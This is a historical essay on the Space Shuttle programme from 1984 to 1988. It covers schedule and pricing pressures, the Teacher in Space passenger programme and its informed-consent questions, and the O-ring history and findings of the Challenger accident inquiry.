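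With costs like these, a low price can make sense when an orbiter would otherwise sit idle, because any customer who pays more than the cost of the extra flight helps cover the fixed costs. NASA used this argument in 1984 against Phillip Salin, an economist and co-founder of a small rocket company, who had told Congress that taxpayers were subsidizing satellite companies and driving cheaper American rockets out of business. The agency replied that its commercial customers were subsidizing the government's launches. Milton Copulos (1984) of the conservative Heritage Foundation made a criticism similar to Salin's in *The Perils of a NASA Space Monopoly*.

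According to L5 News (1985), the magazine of a group that promoted space settlement, Salin asked NASA why the country was considering spending $2 billion on another orbiter instead of flying the existing ones more often, if another launch cost only about $50 million. His answer was that each extra flight from the same fleet was getting harder and more expensive. Hanushek made the same point more cautiously, warning that pricing at the cost of one more flight was valid only while the system had spare capacity, of which it had very little by the end of 1985.

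### How one faulty satellite disrupted four missions

A booking committed NASA to a date and a place in a particular cargo bay. NASA organized the long sequence of work behind each booking around three "freeze points". Fifteen months before launch, planners fixed the date, the orbiter and the main payloads. At 7.7 months, they settled the flight design, cargo fittings and software requirements. At five months, they fixed the crew's timetable, the small cabin experiments and any payload specialists, who came from outside the astronaut corps and flew for a particular customer or purpose. Many later tasks depended on earlier ones. Programmers could not finish the flight software until engineers had designed the flight, and the crew could not practise the mission in a simulator until the software was ready.

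*Mission Planning and Operation Team Report* (Holloway and Draughon, 1986) describes a fault found days before a launch. In February 1985, mission 51-E (NASA had by then replaced STS numbers with codes like this) was on the launch pad carrying a NASA tracking satellite and Telesat, a commercial communications satellite, when engineers found a battery problem in the tracking satellite. NASA took the Shuttle back from the pad and eventually cancelled the mission.

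| Mission | Original plan | Plan after the battery problem |
|---|---|---|
| 51-E, February 1985 | Launch the tracking satellite and Telesat | No flight |
| 51-D, April 1985 | Launch a Syncom satellite; retrieve a large set of experiments from orbit | Launch Syncom and Telesat |
| 61-I, 1986 | Launch an Insat satellite | Retrieve the experiments |
| 61-M, July 1986 | Not on the schedule | Launch the tracking satellite and Insat |

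NASA chose to give its customer Telesat an early launch instead of making it wait for an empty slot, so Telesat took the retrieval's place on 51-D. The retrieval then moved to 61-I, displacing Insat. The tracking satellite still needed a launch, so planners created mission 61-M and delayed the later flights of 1986 to make room for it. They later moved Insat back for other reasons. NASA officially approved 51-D's new cargo long after the last freeze point, only five weeks before the mission flew.

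Customers could also set off a chain of changes. The owner of the Westar satellite told NASA that it would prefer a launch in March 1986 to one in December 1985, but made no formal request because that might have meant paying a penalty. NASA agreed to the later date. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced major cargo changes on four missions to this change, including 51-L, Challenger's last. That may put too much of the blame on Westar. Holloway and Draughon explain that 51-L had been holding a place for one of the two satellites that astronauts brought home in November 1984, and that NASA postponed the satellite's relaunch because nobody had bought it. They add that another of the four missions was cancelled for separate reasons. But the commission also found that NASA had never imposed the penalties available to it, so customers had little reason not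 to ask for changes.

Changes like these were common. On the missions from 41-C to 51-L, more than 20 percent of the major cargo changes came less than five months before launch, when a change could increase the resources needed by about 30 percent. In mid-1985 and early 1986, staff and facilities worked at roughly twice the budgeted flight rate for two or three months at a time. Small additions, such as experiments or members of Congress joining a crew, also took up time. Harold Draughon, who managed mission integration at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, told the commission that he spent more than half his time on unimportant items, such as chicken eggs, because they arrived so late.

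### Training, overtime and spare parts

NASA could solve some of these problems by paying contractors to do several jobs at once, but that helped much less with work that had to happen in sequence, and crew training came last. Crews were supposed to start practising their own mission in the simulator 77 days before launch, but in January 1986 planners expected the crews of the coming flights to start closer and closer to launch. Henry Hartsfield, who had flown on STS-4, told the commission that the crew of 61-H would have had to average 31 hours in the simulator, presumably each week, and the crew of 61-K 33 hours. He called this "ridiculous" and expected that someone would have had to insist on a delay.

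NASA had only two of these simulators, both out of date, and they could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. NASA planned 15 flights for 1986 and 24 for 1989 or 1990 (the two accident inquiries give different years). Funding to improve the simulators was minimal and spread over ten years.

Holloway and Draughon found less strain at Johnson than this might suggest. Overtime among the staff who planned and supported flights was usually between 4 and 8 percent of hours worked, and they could take their holidays. Holloway and Draughon concluded that these staff were not regularly overworked, and that Challenger's crew had completed all its required training. Both men held senior jobs in the organization they were reviewing, but their conclusion rests on time records, and they were frank about other problems. For example, they noted that launch delays had historically given the planners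 the extra time they needed.

Conditions were worse at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where technicians prepared the vehicles. Overtime reached almost 28 percent in some departments, and many contract employees worked at least 72 hours a week. On 6 January 1986, less than five minutes before a planned launch, workers mistakenly drained liquid oxygen from the Shuttle. Investigators named fatigue and shift work as major causes.

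In 1975 NASA projected that technicians would need 10 working days to prepare a returned orbiter to fly again. By the end of 1985 the average was 67 days. If each flight took about a week, four orbiters at that pace could make about 20 flights a year, short of NASA's goal of 24, even with no bad weather, accidents or faulty satellites. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, the most it had flown in a year.

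Spare parts were another weak point. NASA planned to have 50,000 items in stock by spring 1986, enough to support 12 flights a year, but only 32,000 had arrived. Managers had deferred purchases since the 1970s to pay for more urgent things, and in October 1985 the orbiter programme lost $83.3 million of the $285.3 million it needed for spares and related support. The commission calculated that deferring $11.2 million of purchases in one year would cost $32.8 million over the next two.

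When a part was missing, technicians took it from another orbiter. Before Challenger's last flight they did this for 45 of the about 300 parts it needed, from ordinary bolts to a fuel cell. Each borrowed part meant working on two vehicles instead of one. Paul Weitz, the deputy head of the astronaut office, told the commission that any work inside an orbiter risked accidental damage, such as from stepping on a bundle of wires or leaving a tool behind. The shortage had not yet seriously delayed any launches, but in the spring of 1986 all four orbiters would be in use, with none left to borrow from. Kennedy's director of Shuttle engineering thought the programme would have been "brought to [its] knees".

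Pressure to keep dates also affected decisions about cargo. NASA planned to launch two spacecraft, Galileo and Ulysses, to Jupiter in May 1986, each with a powerful upper stage called Centaur in the shuttle's cargo bay. If they missed the launch period, they would have to wait about a year for the planets to line up again. Centaur carried highly volatile liquid fuel, which the crew would have to dump before returning to Florida if they aborted the launch. In November 1985 NASA's payload safety panel was still raising serious concerns, and the agency had already granted several safety waivers. NASA planned safety improvements for the military version of Centaur but left them off the first two Centaurs to save time. After the Challenger accident, it spent more than $75 million on improving those two as well.

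### The commission's dilemma

According to the commission, NASA staff "checked and rechecked everything" before a Shuttle flight, which took a great deal of time and labour. The commission considered this appropriate and necessary for a vehicle still in development, but NASA could not prepare 24 flights a year this way.

To fly more often without lowering its standards, NASA would have had to simplify the work. Specialists would have had to review each task, decide what they could safely standardize or automate, and build new tools for it. But the same specialists were preparing the next flight, which always took priority, so they had less time for these improvements as the schedule grew busier. One manager said that even a tool for predicting the effects of a cargo change went unbuilt because everybody was too busy. Meanwhile, NASA was losing skilled staff to retirement and to the space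 station. In January 1986 it also moved Johnson Space Center's contract workers to a single new company, and in some important areas a good part of the workforce decided not to transfer.

The commission therefore criticised NASA both for treating an experimental vehicle as operational and for adopting the timetable of an operational service without paying for most of what supports one. An airline or a squadron flying on a schedule has a stock of spare parts, regular maintenance and enough simulators. NASA still had the methods of a test programme, but too little time to apply them. The commission warned that "operational" should never mean less commitment to safety or fewer resources for each flight.

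### The case for flying more often

There was a good argument against cutting the schedule. Most of the Shuttle's costs were fixed, so flying less would make each remaining flight more expensive. Customers might then leave for Ariane, which would raise the cost per flight again. Orbital Sciences Corporation, which circulated a petition in July 1984, argued that NASA could best recover its costs by "maximizing use" of the Shuttle. Other companies compared the subsidy to the land that governments once gave to railroads.

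Frequent flights should also help engineers learn about the vehicle. A fault that occurs once in 20 flights might take more than two years to appear at nine flights a year, but only ten months at 24. Costs also tend to fall with practice, commonly by 10 to 20 percent in the aerospace industry each time the total number of launches or units built doubles. If the Shuttle was expensive because it was new, flying it less often would delay those savings.

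These benefits depended on flight rates NASA had not reached. According to L5 News, the engineer Eric Drexler calculated that NASA's cost projections for 1984 to 1988 required costs to fall by more than 30 percent with each doubling. The Congressional Budget Office later compared the cost of a new orbiter with that of buying expendable rockets to do the same work until 2000. The orbiter was cheaper if it added four flights a year, at $4.3 billion against $5.0 billion, but the rockets were cheaper if it added three flights or fewer, and cost about half as much for a single flight a year. In 1985 the fleet averaged just over two flights per orbiter, although Atlantis did not fly until October.

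NASA might have flown more often with the same staff if it had been stricter with its customers. Tommy Holloway, head of the flight directors' office, told the commission that with limited resources the agency had to choose between a high flight rate and the freedom to change payloads. NASA had tried to offer both. With firm rules about cargo, it could have raised the rate gradually as the simulators, spare parts and software caught up, which is roughly what Holloway and Draughon recommended after the accident.

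The argument from experience also holds only if engineers have time to study one flight before the next. By January 1986 they were having difficulty analysing all the data in time. NASA held the formal meeting to certify Challenger's last mission for launch, the Flight Readiness Review, while the crew of the previous Shuttle flight was still in orbit.

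## Civilian passengers, 1983–1986

Bill Nelson, a congressman from Florida, was in orbit during that review. By then NASA had been flying people from outside its astronaut corps for a little over two years, first scientists who ran experiments and then people who went mainly as observers.

### From scientists to a senator

The first payload specialists were Byron Lichtenberg of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Ulf Merbold of the European Space Agency. They flew in November 1983 with Spacelab, a laboratory that fitted in the cargo bay. Other scientists chose the payload specialists. In July 1983, NASA's Houston staff newspaper reported, in the issue headed *Latest flight brings transitions to the program*, that a working group of researchers had picked four candidates for a later Spacelab flight, two of whom would fly.

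Companies and governments with cargo aboard could also send someone. Charles Walker, an engineer at McDonnell Douglas, flew three times in 1984 and 1985 with the company's equipment for purifying drugs. The Air Force sent officers with its secret payloads. In June 1985 Prince Sultan bin Salman, a 28-year-old Saudi Air Force pilot, spent a week in orbit on a mission that launched a satellite for the Arab states.

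Senator Jake Garn of Utah flew for seven days in April 1985 as a "congressional observer." He had no cargo to look after, and he took part in a demonstration of how toys behave without gravity. *Civilians in Space* explains that NASA hoped to show that the Shuttle was safe enough for ordinary people. NASA presumably also wanted to please Garn, who chaired a committee overseeing the agency.

Nelson flew on mission 61-C in January 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident lists his assignment among the late changes that disrupted the schedule. NASA added him two months before the planned launch, when the mission already had a full crew of seven, so the agency moved Gregory Jarvis, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft, to mission 51-L on Challenger. Jarvis died on that flight on 28 January, ten days after Nelson landed.

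### The Space Flight Participant Program

NASA had meanwhile been working out how to choose passengers from the general public. Ladwig (2017, *NASA Headquarters Oral History Project*) recalled that NASA's head, James Beggs, had grown tired of calls and letters from self-declared VIPs who thought they should fly. Beggs passed the problem to NASA's outside advisory council, which set up a task force under John Naugle, an aerospace executive. Its members included the novelist James Michener and Richard Truly, the pilot of STS-2.

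In June 1983, the task force reported that flying private citizens was feasible and desirable, but recommended sending no more than four or five before 1990. One option was a national lottery, but most of the people it consulted preferred to send someone with a purpose, as military and scientific expeditions do, and especially someone who could describe the experience to others. This preference fit the law that created NASA, which required the agency to spread information about its work as widely as practicable.

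Passengers would need about 100 hours of training. According to a magazine summary relayed in *Want to Ride on the Shuttle?* (Glauer, 1983), the training would be spread over two months, and each passenger would become a temporary NASA employee. The task force also warned NASA to avoid "public relations gimmicks" and anything that looked self-serving.

The task force said that NASA had to deal with several flight safety questions, as well as legal and practical ones, before any programme could begin. NASA's summary of the task force's report does not estimate the danger, though the comparison with expeditions implied that there was some. Newspaper readers could get a different impression from The Christian Science Monitor, which introduced the recommendation by saying that the Shuttle was making space flight "so routine" that it was time to plan for passengers.

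The task force suggested three kinds of communicator: a broadcaster, a writer or an educator. Journalists expected to go first, but an internal NASA committee chose a teacher. Ladwig, who managed the programme, recalled a feeling that teachers had a poor reputation and got too little credit. Beggs approved the choice on 21 June 1984, and Reagan announced it on 27 August, ten weeks before a presidential election. The National Education Association, a teachers' union that supported Reagan's opponent, called it a publicity stunt.

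Reagan had said that a teacher would be the "first citizen passenger". Education Week's *Senator's Possible Space Flight Clouds Teacher-In-Space Plan* (1984) reported that by November, Garn's possible flight had complicated that promise. Both Garn and Nelson flew before any teacher did.

More than 40,000 people asked for application forms, and about 11,400 teachers completed them. State and other panels narrowed the applicants to 114 nominees, who gathered in Washington in June 1985. A national panel interviewed them there and chose ten finalists. The panel included four former astronauts and a co-inventor of the artificial heart, as well as a basketball player and a television actress, who were there to judge how a teacher might cope with fame.

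On 19 July 1985, Vice President George Bush named Christa McAuliffe, a social studies teacher from Concord, New Hampshire, to fly on the Shuttle. Her backup was Barbara Morgan, who taught second grade in McCall, Idaho. According to NASA's *40 Years Ago*, both reported to Houston on 9 September and trained for four months, learning the Shuttle's systems, practicing emergency drills and flying in jets. McAuliffe planned to teach two live lessons from orbit and film six demonstrations.

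### Why NASA removed the ejection seats

The passengers had less protection than the test pilots. During the first four flights, Columbia's two crew members sat in modified ejection seats from the SR-71 spy plane. NASA had always planned to stop using the seats after the test flights. It deactivated them after STS-4 and removed them after STS-9. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA installed no other escape system until after the Challenger accident.

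NASA also had a practical reason to remove the ejection seats. The flight deck had room for only two, and a redesign might have added a few more but never enough for a full crew. With a larger crew aboard, only the commander and pilot could have ejected. NASA could have kept the seats only by flying crews of two, which would have ruled out most of the Shuttle's intended work.

The ejection seats gave little protection during launch, because of the boosters' exhaust and because a pilot needed about 15 seconds to recognise a disaster, eject and get clear. They were much more useful on the way down, from about 100,000 feet to the runway.

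Only a crew cabin that could separate from the orbiter and descend by parachute might have saved everyone during the climb. In 1971 Rockwell, which went on to build the orbiter, estimated that such a cabin would add 14,000 pounds and cost $292 million to develop, compared with 1,760 pounds and $10 million for ordinary ejection seats. By 1986 the estimated weight added by rebuilding an existing orbiter with such a cabin was as much as 30,000 pounds, nearly half the cargo the Shuttle was supposed to carry.

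Even this cabin would probably have needed a way to stop the boosters' thrust first, and the shock of stopping it might have broken up the vehicle. On 12 July 1982, eight days after Reagan's speech, a senior NASA official asked engineers to look at the problem again. Gerald Griffin, the director of the Johnson Space Center, replied that more study "would not be productive". He thought the relevant booster failures were either very unlikely or the kind of structural risk that NASA normally accepted. He also advised against more work on bailing out or landing in the sea, although a Shuttle that lost two of its main engines in the first five or six minutes would have had to come down on water. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no evidence that a crew would survive such a landing.

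The engineers faced real difficulties, and a heavy escape system would have added risks. But these problems did not make the launch safer for a crew of seven than it had been for two. NASA relied on preventing failures, and after four flights it could not yet know how well it was preventing them.

The commission thought it highly unlikely that any of the systems it examined would have saved Challenger's crew, because the failure came quickly and without warning. Later evidence makes this slightly less certain. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster* (2026) reports that at least some of the crew were probably alive after the breakup, perhaps for as long as two minutes, in a cabin they could not control. Parachutes on the cabin might have helped them, but only if the parachutes had also survived.

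### What the teachers heard about the danger

Astronauts gave the teachers the plainest warnings. Dick Scobee, who would command Challenger's last flight, spoke to the nominees in Washington with two of his future crewmates, Judith Resnik and Michael Smith. Ladwig remembered him as direct and serious. Not everyone found the safety talk memorable, and one teacher later compared it to the instructions on a bottle of oven cleaner.

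Scobee also spoke separately to the ten finalists. His widow, June, told the Washington Post (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer) that he worried NASA was making the Shuttle sound too safe to them. "And we know it's still a test vehicle", she recalled him saying. "It's not a commercial flight." She thought this would be a good time for anyone to back out, but nobody did. Bob Foerster, one of the ten, remembers meeting Scobee in his hotel room, and the Concord Monitor's *Forty years later, NASA and those who knew Christa McAuliffe still mourn* (2026) reports that all ten understood the risks.

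Shafer (1999), a NASA engineer, gave a different account of the withdrawals in an online post, *Shuttle safety*. Shafer wrote that a friend among the finalists had described extensive briefings in Houston and an offer to withdraw privately, which between ten and twenty teachers supposedly accepted, some because of the danger. Only ten finalists went to Houston, and all ten were at the White House on 19 July, so the number cannot be right for that group. Some of the 114 nominees may have withdrawn earlier. The story is second-hand, but it supports the other evidence that the teachers heard about the risk.

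NASA's officials were more reassuring. In a briefing quoted in Robert Hohler's 1986 biography of McAuliffe, one of them told her that a backup would take over if a crucial part failed. His example was hot gas burning through a solid rocket booster, the kind of failure that later killed her. "If one of those rockets goes, why, it's pretty bad", he said, but he assured her that NASA had guarded against it.

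She also saw some of the Shuttle's problems herself. On 12 July 1985 she watched a Challenger launch stop three seconds before liftoff because of a faulty valve. When it launched on 29 July, one of its engines shut down during the climb. Two days later the television host Johnny Carson asked whether this frightened her, and she replied that she saw the Shuttle as "a very safe program". In private she was less sure, and during her training she asked June Scobee whether it was really safe. June answered that no one knew for certain, but that it was safe enough for her to encourage her husband to fly.

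Passengers in the programme also had to sign an agreement with NASA. Under NASA's April 1984 regulation, *14 C.F.R. Subpart 1214.17—Space Flight Participants*, the agreement would set out individual rights and responsibilities. Under a version amended in 1991, it would also cover matters such as pay, insurance and liability. Neither the original selection rules nor the later amendments require NASA to tell passengers how likely an accident is.

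McAuliffe's family could still negotiate a settlement after her death, whatever she had signed. In December 1986, her family, Jarvis's family and the families of two career astronauts agreed to give up further claims against NASA and its contractors. Time's *Space Out of Court Settlement* reported that each family was expected to receive $750,000 or more.

### Was this informed consent?

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that NASA's exaggerated claims of reliability had the serious consequence of encouraging ordinary citizens to fly on the Shuttle "as if it had attained the safety of an ordinary airliner". He wrote that astronauts, like test pilots, should know their risks. He praised McAuliffe's courage and thought she was closer to understanding the true danger than NASA's managers would have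 people believe.

Those who defend McAuliffe's choice can point to Scobee's warning, the failures she had seen and the question she asked his wife. She was an adult who had competed hard for the seat, and it would be unfair to treat her as a dupe. Some of the other finalists stood by their choice after the accident. "I'd go tomorrow if they'd let me", Niki Wenger told Crawford (1986), in *Finalists Knew of Risks on ‘the Frontier’*. These statements are good evidence that a franker briefing would not have deterred everyone, though the finalists had just spent months as NASA's ambassadors and may have been unusually loyal.

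NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while some of its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. A volunteer might reasonably accept the lower risk and refuse the higher one. A warning that spaceflight is serious business is consistent with either figure, so a volunteer could not learn from it how dangerous the flight was. None of the surviving accounts of the briefings mentions the engineers' estimate.

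On the day McAuliffe appeared with Carson, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned his managers in writing that damage to the O-ring seals could lead to loss of life. McAuliffe did not know of this danger, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the astronauts did not either. Feynman's contrast with test pilots therefore only partly holds, since Scobee had not heard about the fault that killed him. Unlike McAuliffe, though, Scobee had enough experience with new aircraft to distrust the general reassurance, and he tried to pass that distrust on.

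Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, had a different objection, which was that the flights were experiments and the risk to McAuliffe was too great. "She should not have been put on that flight", The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes him as saying. His objection would apply even if she had fully understood and accepted the risk. A test pilot takes the risk because somebody has to fly the machine to learn how it behaves, whereas McAuliffe's lessons could have waited. The best answer to Keel is that people accept danger for many purposes besides testing, and she thought education was worth it. That answer is much stronger if NASA told her what its engineers thought of the danger.

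### The policy after Challenger

At first NASA meant to continue the civilian flights. In February 1986 it invited Morgan to take McAuliffe's place, and she appeared to accept, according to Education Week (1986). NASA had planned for the next passenger to be a journalist. About 1,700 had applied and NASA had a list of 40 semifinalists, but after the accident the project went no further.

James Fletcher, who had returned to lead NASA, said in October 1988 that the agency had a commitment to Morgan. Education Week (1988) reported that another official thought it unlikely that any teacher would fly soon. NASA cancelled the Teacher in Space project in 1990. Its 1991 regulation still promised a teacher the first seat once passengers could fly again, but ruled out such flights in the near term. Payload specialists did return, but NASA's rules now gave first consideration to its own mission specialists,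 the career astronauts who handled cargo and experiments.

The question came up again in 1998, when NASA was deciding whether to fly John Glenn, a senator in his seventies and the first American to orbit the Earth. Ladwig asked in a meeting what flying Glenn would mean for Morgan. He credits Fred Gregory, then NASA's head of safety, with the solution, which was to make her an astronaut if people were nervous about flying another civilian.

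Morgan began full astronaut training that August, and NASA assigned her to a space station mission in 2002. The loss of Columbia delayed the mission, and she flew in August 2007 as a mission specialist on Endeavour, the orbiter built to replace Challenger.

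## The Challenger accident and the first official verdict, 1986–1988

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Six days later Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The commission traced the loss to the joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster, where hot gas had destroyed the rubber seals. Engineers had been finding damage to such seals since the second Shuttle flight.

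### The joint and its two seals

Morton Thiokol, a company with a plant in Utah, won the booster contract in 1973 mainly because its bid was the lowest of four. NASA's evaluators ranked it last for design and development, but they praised its joint. Each joint in the Air Force's Titan rocket had one rubber O-ring, whereas each of Thiokol's had two, with a port between them for leak tests.

The steel rim of one segment fitted into a slot around the rim of the next. The O-rings lay in grooves between the rims, and putty filled the space on the inner side. Engineers expected the gas at ignition to push the putty outwards, compressing the air trapped behind it, which would press the first O-ring, the primary, tightly into the gap. If the primary leaked, the secondary would seal in the same way. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected flame to touch the rubber.

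In 1977 Thiokol filled a casing with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The casing held, but the joint bent open, although the company had calculated that it would close. The gap widened by as much as 0.052 inches, which loosened the seals when they had to work. Thiokol did not think this would cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos, in 1978 and 1979, that his branch chief signed and sent to more senior managers. The commission found no reply to either.

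In 1980 a NASA certification committee asked for full-scale firings of the solid rocket motor with the propellant at 40 to 90 °F. It judged the existing evidence marginal for the first flight and "inadequate to provide operational program reliability". NASA answered that the tests it had done or planned were enough, and the committee accepted the motor that September.

NASA also graded each part by what would happen if it failed. Criticality 1 meant the loss of the crew or vehicle, and 1R meant the same for a part with a backup. NASA listed the joint as 1R in November 1980, although, according to the entry, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor passed 40 percent of its maximum pressure. Marshall's managers concluded from new tests in May 1982 that it might not. They changed the grade to Criticality 1 on 17 December, five months after the Shuttle officially became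 operational.

Under its new grade, the joint broke a programme rule that critical systems must survive one failure, so it needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, signed it in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. He later told the commission that people had considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had". Several managers still believed the secondary ring would work unless a joint's parts fitted unusually badly, and paperwork at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R after the accident.

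### What came back from the flights

After almost every launch, engineers could take apart and inspect the joints of the recovered boosters, and they found two kinds of damage. In erosion, a jet of hot gas ate away part of an O-ring. In blow-by, gas got past an O-ring before it had sealed and left soot on the other side. Both occurred in the field joints, which technicians assembled at the launch site, and in the joints that held the nozzles.

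| Flight | Joint temperature (°F) | Main finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70 | Primary ring in a field joint eroded by 0.053 inches | No mention at the top-level review for STS-3 |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | "Technical issue"; acceptable |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53 | Blow-by in two field joints; first heat damage to a secondary ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
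| 51-B, April 1985 | 75 | Primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed; secondary eroded | Launch constraint, then six waivers in a row |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75 | Blow-by in two field joints | No mention at the top-level review for 61-B |
| 61-C, January 1986 | 58 | Erosion in a field joint; damage in both nozzle joints | Found after Challenger's top-level review |

The leak test contributed to the joint damage. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, but at low pressure the putty could hold the air in and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger test blew holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes directed jets of flame at the rubber. The share of flights with damaged nozzle joints rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA knew about the holes but kept the stronger test because it showed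 that the ring could seal. The commission also reports field-joint damage on more than half of the missions after the change. However, its flight-by-flight table lists such damage on only six of the fifteen before Challenger, still a much higher rate than one of the first nine.

After 41-B, Thiokol calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in the laboratory. This margin of about 5 percent became the main argument for flying with erosion. Then the nozzle ring on 51-B lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum.

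Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one never had. He blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, argued that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too. Mulloy replied that the field joints were already tested at a higher pressure. That was a reason to expect their primary rings to seal at ignition, but only if the rubber behaved in flight as it had during the test.

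An O-ring had a fraction of a second to seal a joint in flight, and cold rubber was slow to spring back into shape. After flight 51-C, Thiokol squeezed a piece of O-ring between two plates, then pulled the plates apart at roughly the speed of an opening joint. At 100 °F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had still not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

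The flight record also suggested that cold made joint damage more likely. The commission counted damaged field joints on three of the 20 flights at 66 °F or above, and on all four at 63 °F or below. One of the 20 was STS-4, whose boosters sank, so three of 19 is the fairer count. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about one in 250. Those four flights also came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure, which might have been the real cause. But even among the fifteen flights with the stronger test, the chance is about one in 90. These figures are rough, and a pattern is easier to find when an accident has already suggested where to look. Still, neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the calculation, which needs only a list of flights and temperatures.

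### What a test programme would have required

Before a test programme flies again, its engineers have to examine what the last flight did to the vehicle and explain anything they did not predict, though they do not have to fix every fault. They also have to keep the next flight within conditions they have already tried, or go beyond them deliberately and in small steps.

For the booster joint, this would have meant telling the top-level review for STS-3 that flame had reached a seal it was never supposed to touch. NASA would then have tested whether the secondary ring could seal the joint on its own. After 51-C, NASA would have set 53 °F as the lowest permitted joint temperature until motors had fired successfully in colder conditions. That rule would not have delayed any of the first 24 flights. After 51-B, NASA would have grounded the boosters until engineers had a calculation that matched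 the damage.

NASA's rules required much of this. Under a 1980 Marshall procedure, an open problem with a critical part blocked further launches until engineers had fixed it or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy imposed such a launch constraint in July 1985, then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. There is no record of a waiver for the last flight. He testified that the constraint obliged him to check before each flight that the latest damage was within NASA's "experience base". That standard became easier to meet as the damage got worse, because each time a Shuttle survived worse damage, the experience base widened to include it.

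The findings also lost detail as they reached higher levels of management. The commission describes a series of briefings at Marshall before the top-level review in Washington. After 51-C, Thiokol and Marshall produced an 18-page analysis that named cold as a factor. Reviewers in Washington saw a single chart, which did not mention temperature and listed the risk as acceptable, partly because of the backup ring that NASA no longer counted as a backup.

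Headquarters got one full account of the erosion history, from Thiokol and Marshall managers in August 1985. They recommended faster work on a fix but said it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the history alone was detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight.

On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for Florida, Thiokol's engineers finally asked for a temperature limit, recommending against launching below 53 °F. Their managers overruled them during a telephone conference that evening, apparently at the urging of officials from Marshall. The joint temperature the next morning was about 31 °F. The commission found that the senior NASA managers who approved the launch never heard about the recommendation.

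### The flight whose results came too late

NASA held the top-level Flight Readiness Review for Challenger on 15 January, while mission 61-C was still in orbit. Inspectors finished examining the boosters from 61-C on 19 January, four days after the review, and found new erosion. The commission notes that Marshall had this result by the day before Challenger's launch.

Something similar happened with the brakes. Challenger was due to make the first landing in Florida since April 1985, when an orbiter burst a tyre there. Inspectors found major damage to the brakes from mission 61-C. The engineer responsible for the brakes at the Johnson Space Center heard about the damage on 27 January but didn't learn how bad it was until 30 January, two days after the accident. The commission wanted NASA to list the inspections it must complete before any further launch.

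The erosion on 61-C probably would not have stopped the Challenger launch by itself. Reviewers had accepted similar damage before, and the review papers for Challenger did not mention O-rings. Mulloy attributed the omission to a clerical error. In December, at Marshall's request, Thiokol had asked to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although work on a fix was continuing, and staff wrongly recorded it as closed. But that entry is dated 23 January, eight days after the review, so the error cannot fully explain the omission.

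A test team would have had a more specific reason to wait, because 61-C was the fourth flight with a joint temperature below 65 °F, and with this result all four had damaged field joints.

### The verdict on "operational"

The commission concluded that NASA's managers "may have forgotten" that the Shuttle was "still in a research and development phase". It attributed this to their past success and to the image of the programme they had promoted. It warned that "the word operational can mislead", and recommended a different attitude, which began with the words "We are going to fly high risk flights this year".

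The words "may have" are cautious, and the speeches by NASA's head that the commission quotes are better evidence of what he told Congress than of what engineers thought. The commission's chapter on safety has firmer evidence. Until 1983, Marshall had to report all problems with flight-critical parts to the Shuttle programme's managers in Houston. That year NASA limited the requirement to parts that several projects shared or that connected one project's hardware to another's. Martin Raines, the safety director at Johnson, had submitted the change, and he explained in May 1986 that the old rules were not productive for the operational phase of the programme.

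As a result, none of Marshall's monthly problem lists for 1984 and 1985 went to the programme's managers. One copy went to a flight control engineer in Houston. An older rule on reporting faults found in flight may still have applied, but its sample form was marked "Flight Test", and the commission thought people might have assumed it had lapsed.

### A false label or a changed belief

Richard Truly, who had flown on STS-2, took charge of NASA's Shuttle work in February 1986. Logsdon's *Return to Flight* quotes his remarks to a trade magazine in September 1988, shortly before flights resumed. Truly said NASA would always have to treat the Shuttle like a test programme. "I don't think calling it operational fooled anybody within the program", he said. He called the label "a signal to the public that shouldn't have been sent", and said he was sorry about it.

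In Truly's view, the people who ran the Shuttle fully understood that it was still experimental, and the mistake was in what the public heard. Some evidence supports this. In January 1984 the headquarters official in charge of space flight wrote to Marshall that NASA was flying solid motors whose basic design and test results it did not understand well. Dick Scobee told the teachers much the same about the whole vehicle. But Truly left NASA in October 1983 and returned only after the accident, so he was away for nearly all of the flights with serious O-ring damage. The 1983 change to the reporting rules also shows that at least one safety director took the word "operational" literally.

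Diane Vaughan gives a different explanation in her chapter of *NASA Cultures*. She calls it the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from the design because earlier ones did no harm. Engineers studied the first damaged ring and calculated that the joint could tolerate more, which set a precedent for the next decision. Later warnings were hard to interpret. Some were mixed, because a clean flight followed a damaged one. Others seemed weak because the circumstances were unusual, such as the record cold before 51-C. By 1985 nozzle damage was so common that it seemed normal. Vaughan argues that the people involved had followed the rules at each step and sincerely believed the joint was an acceptable risk.

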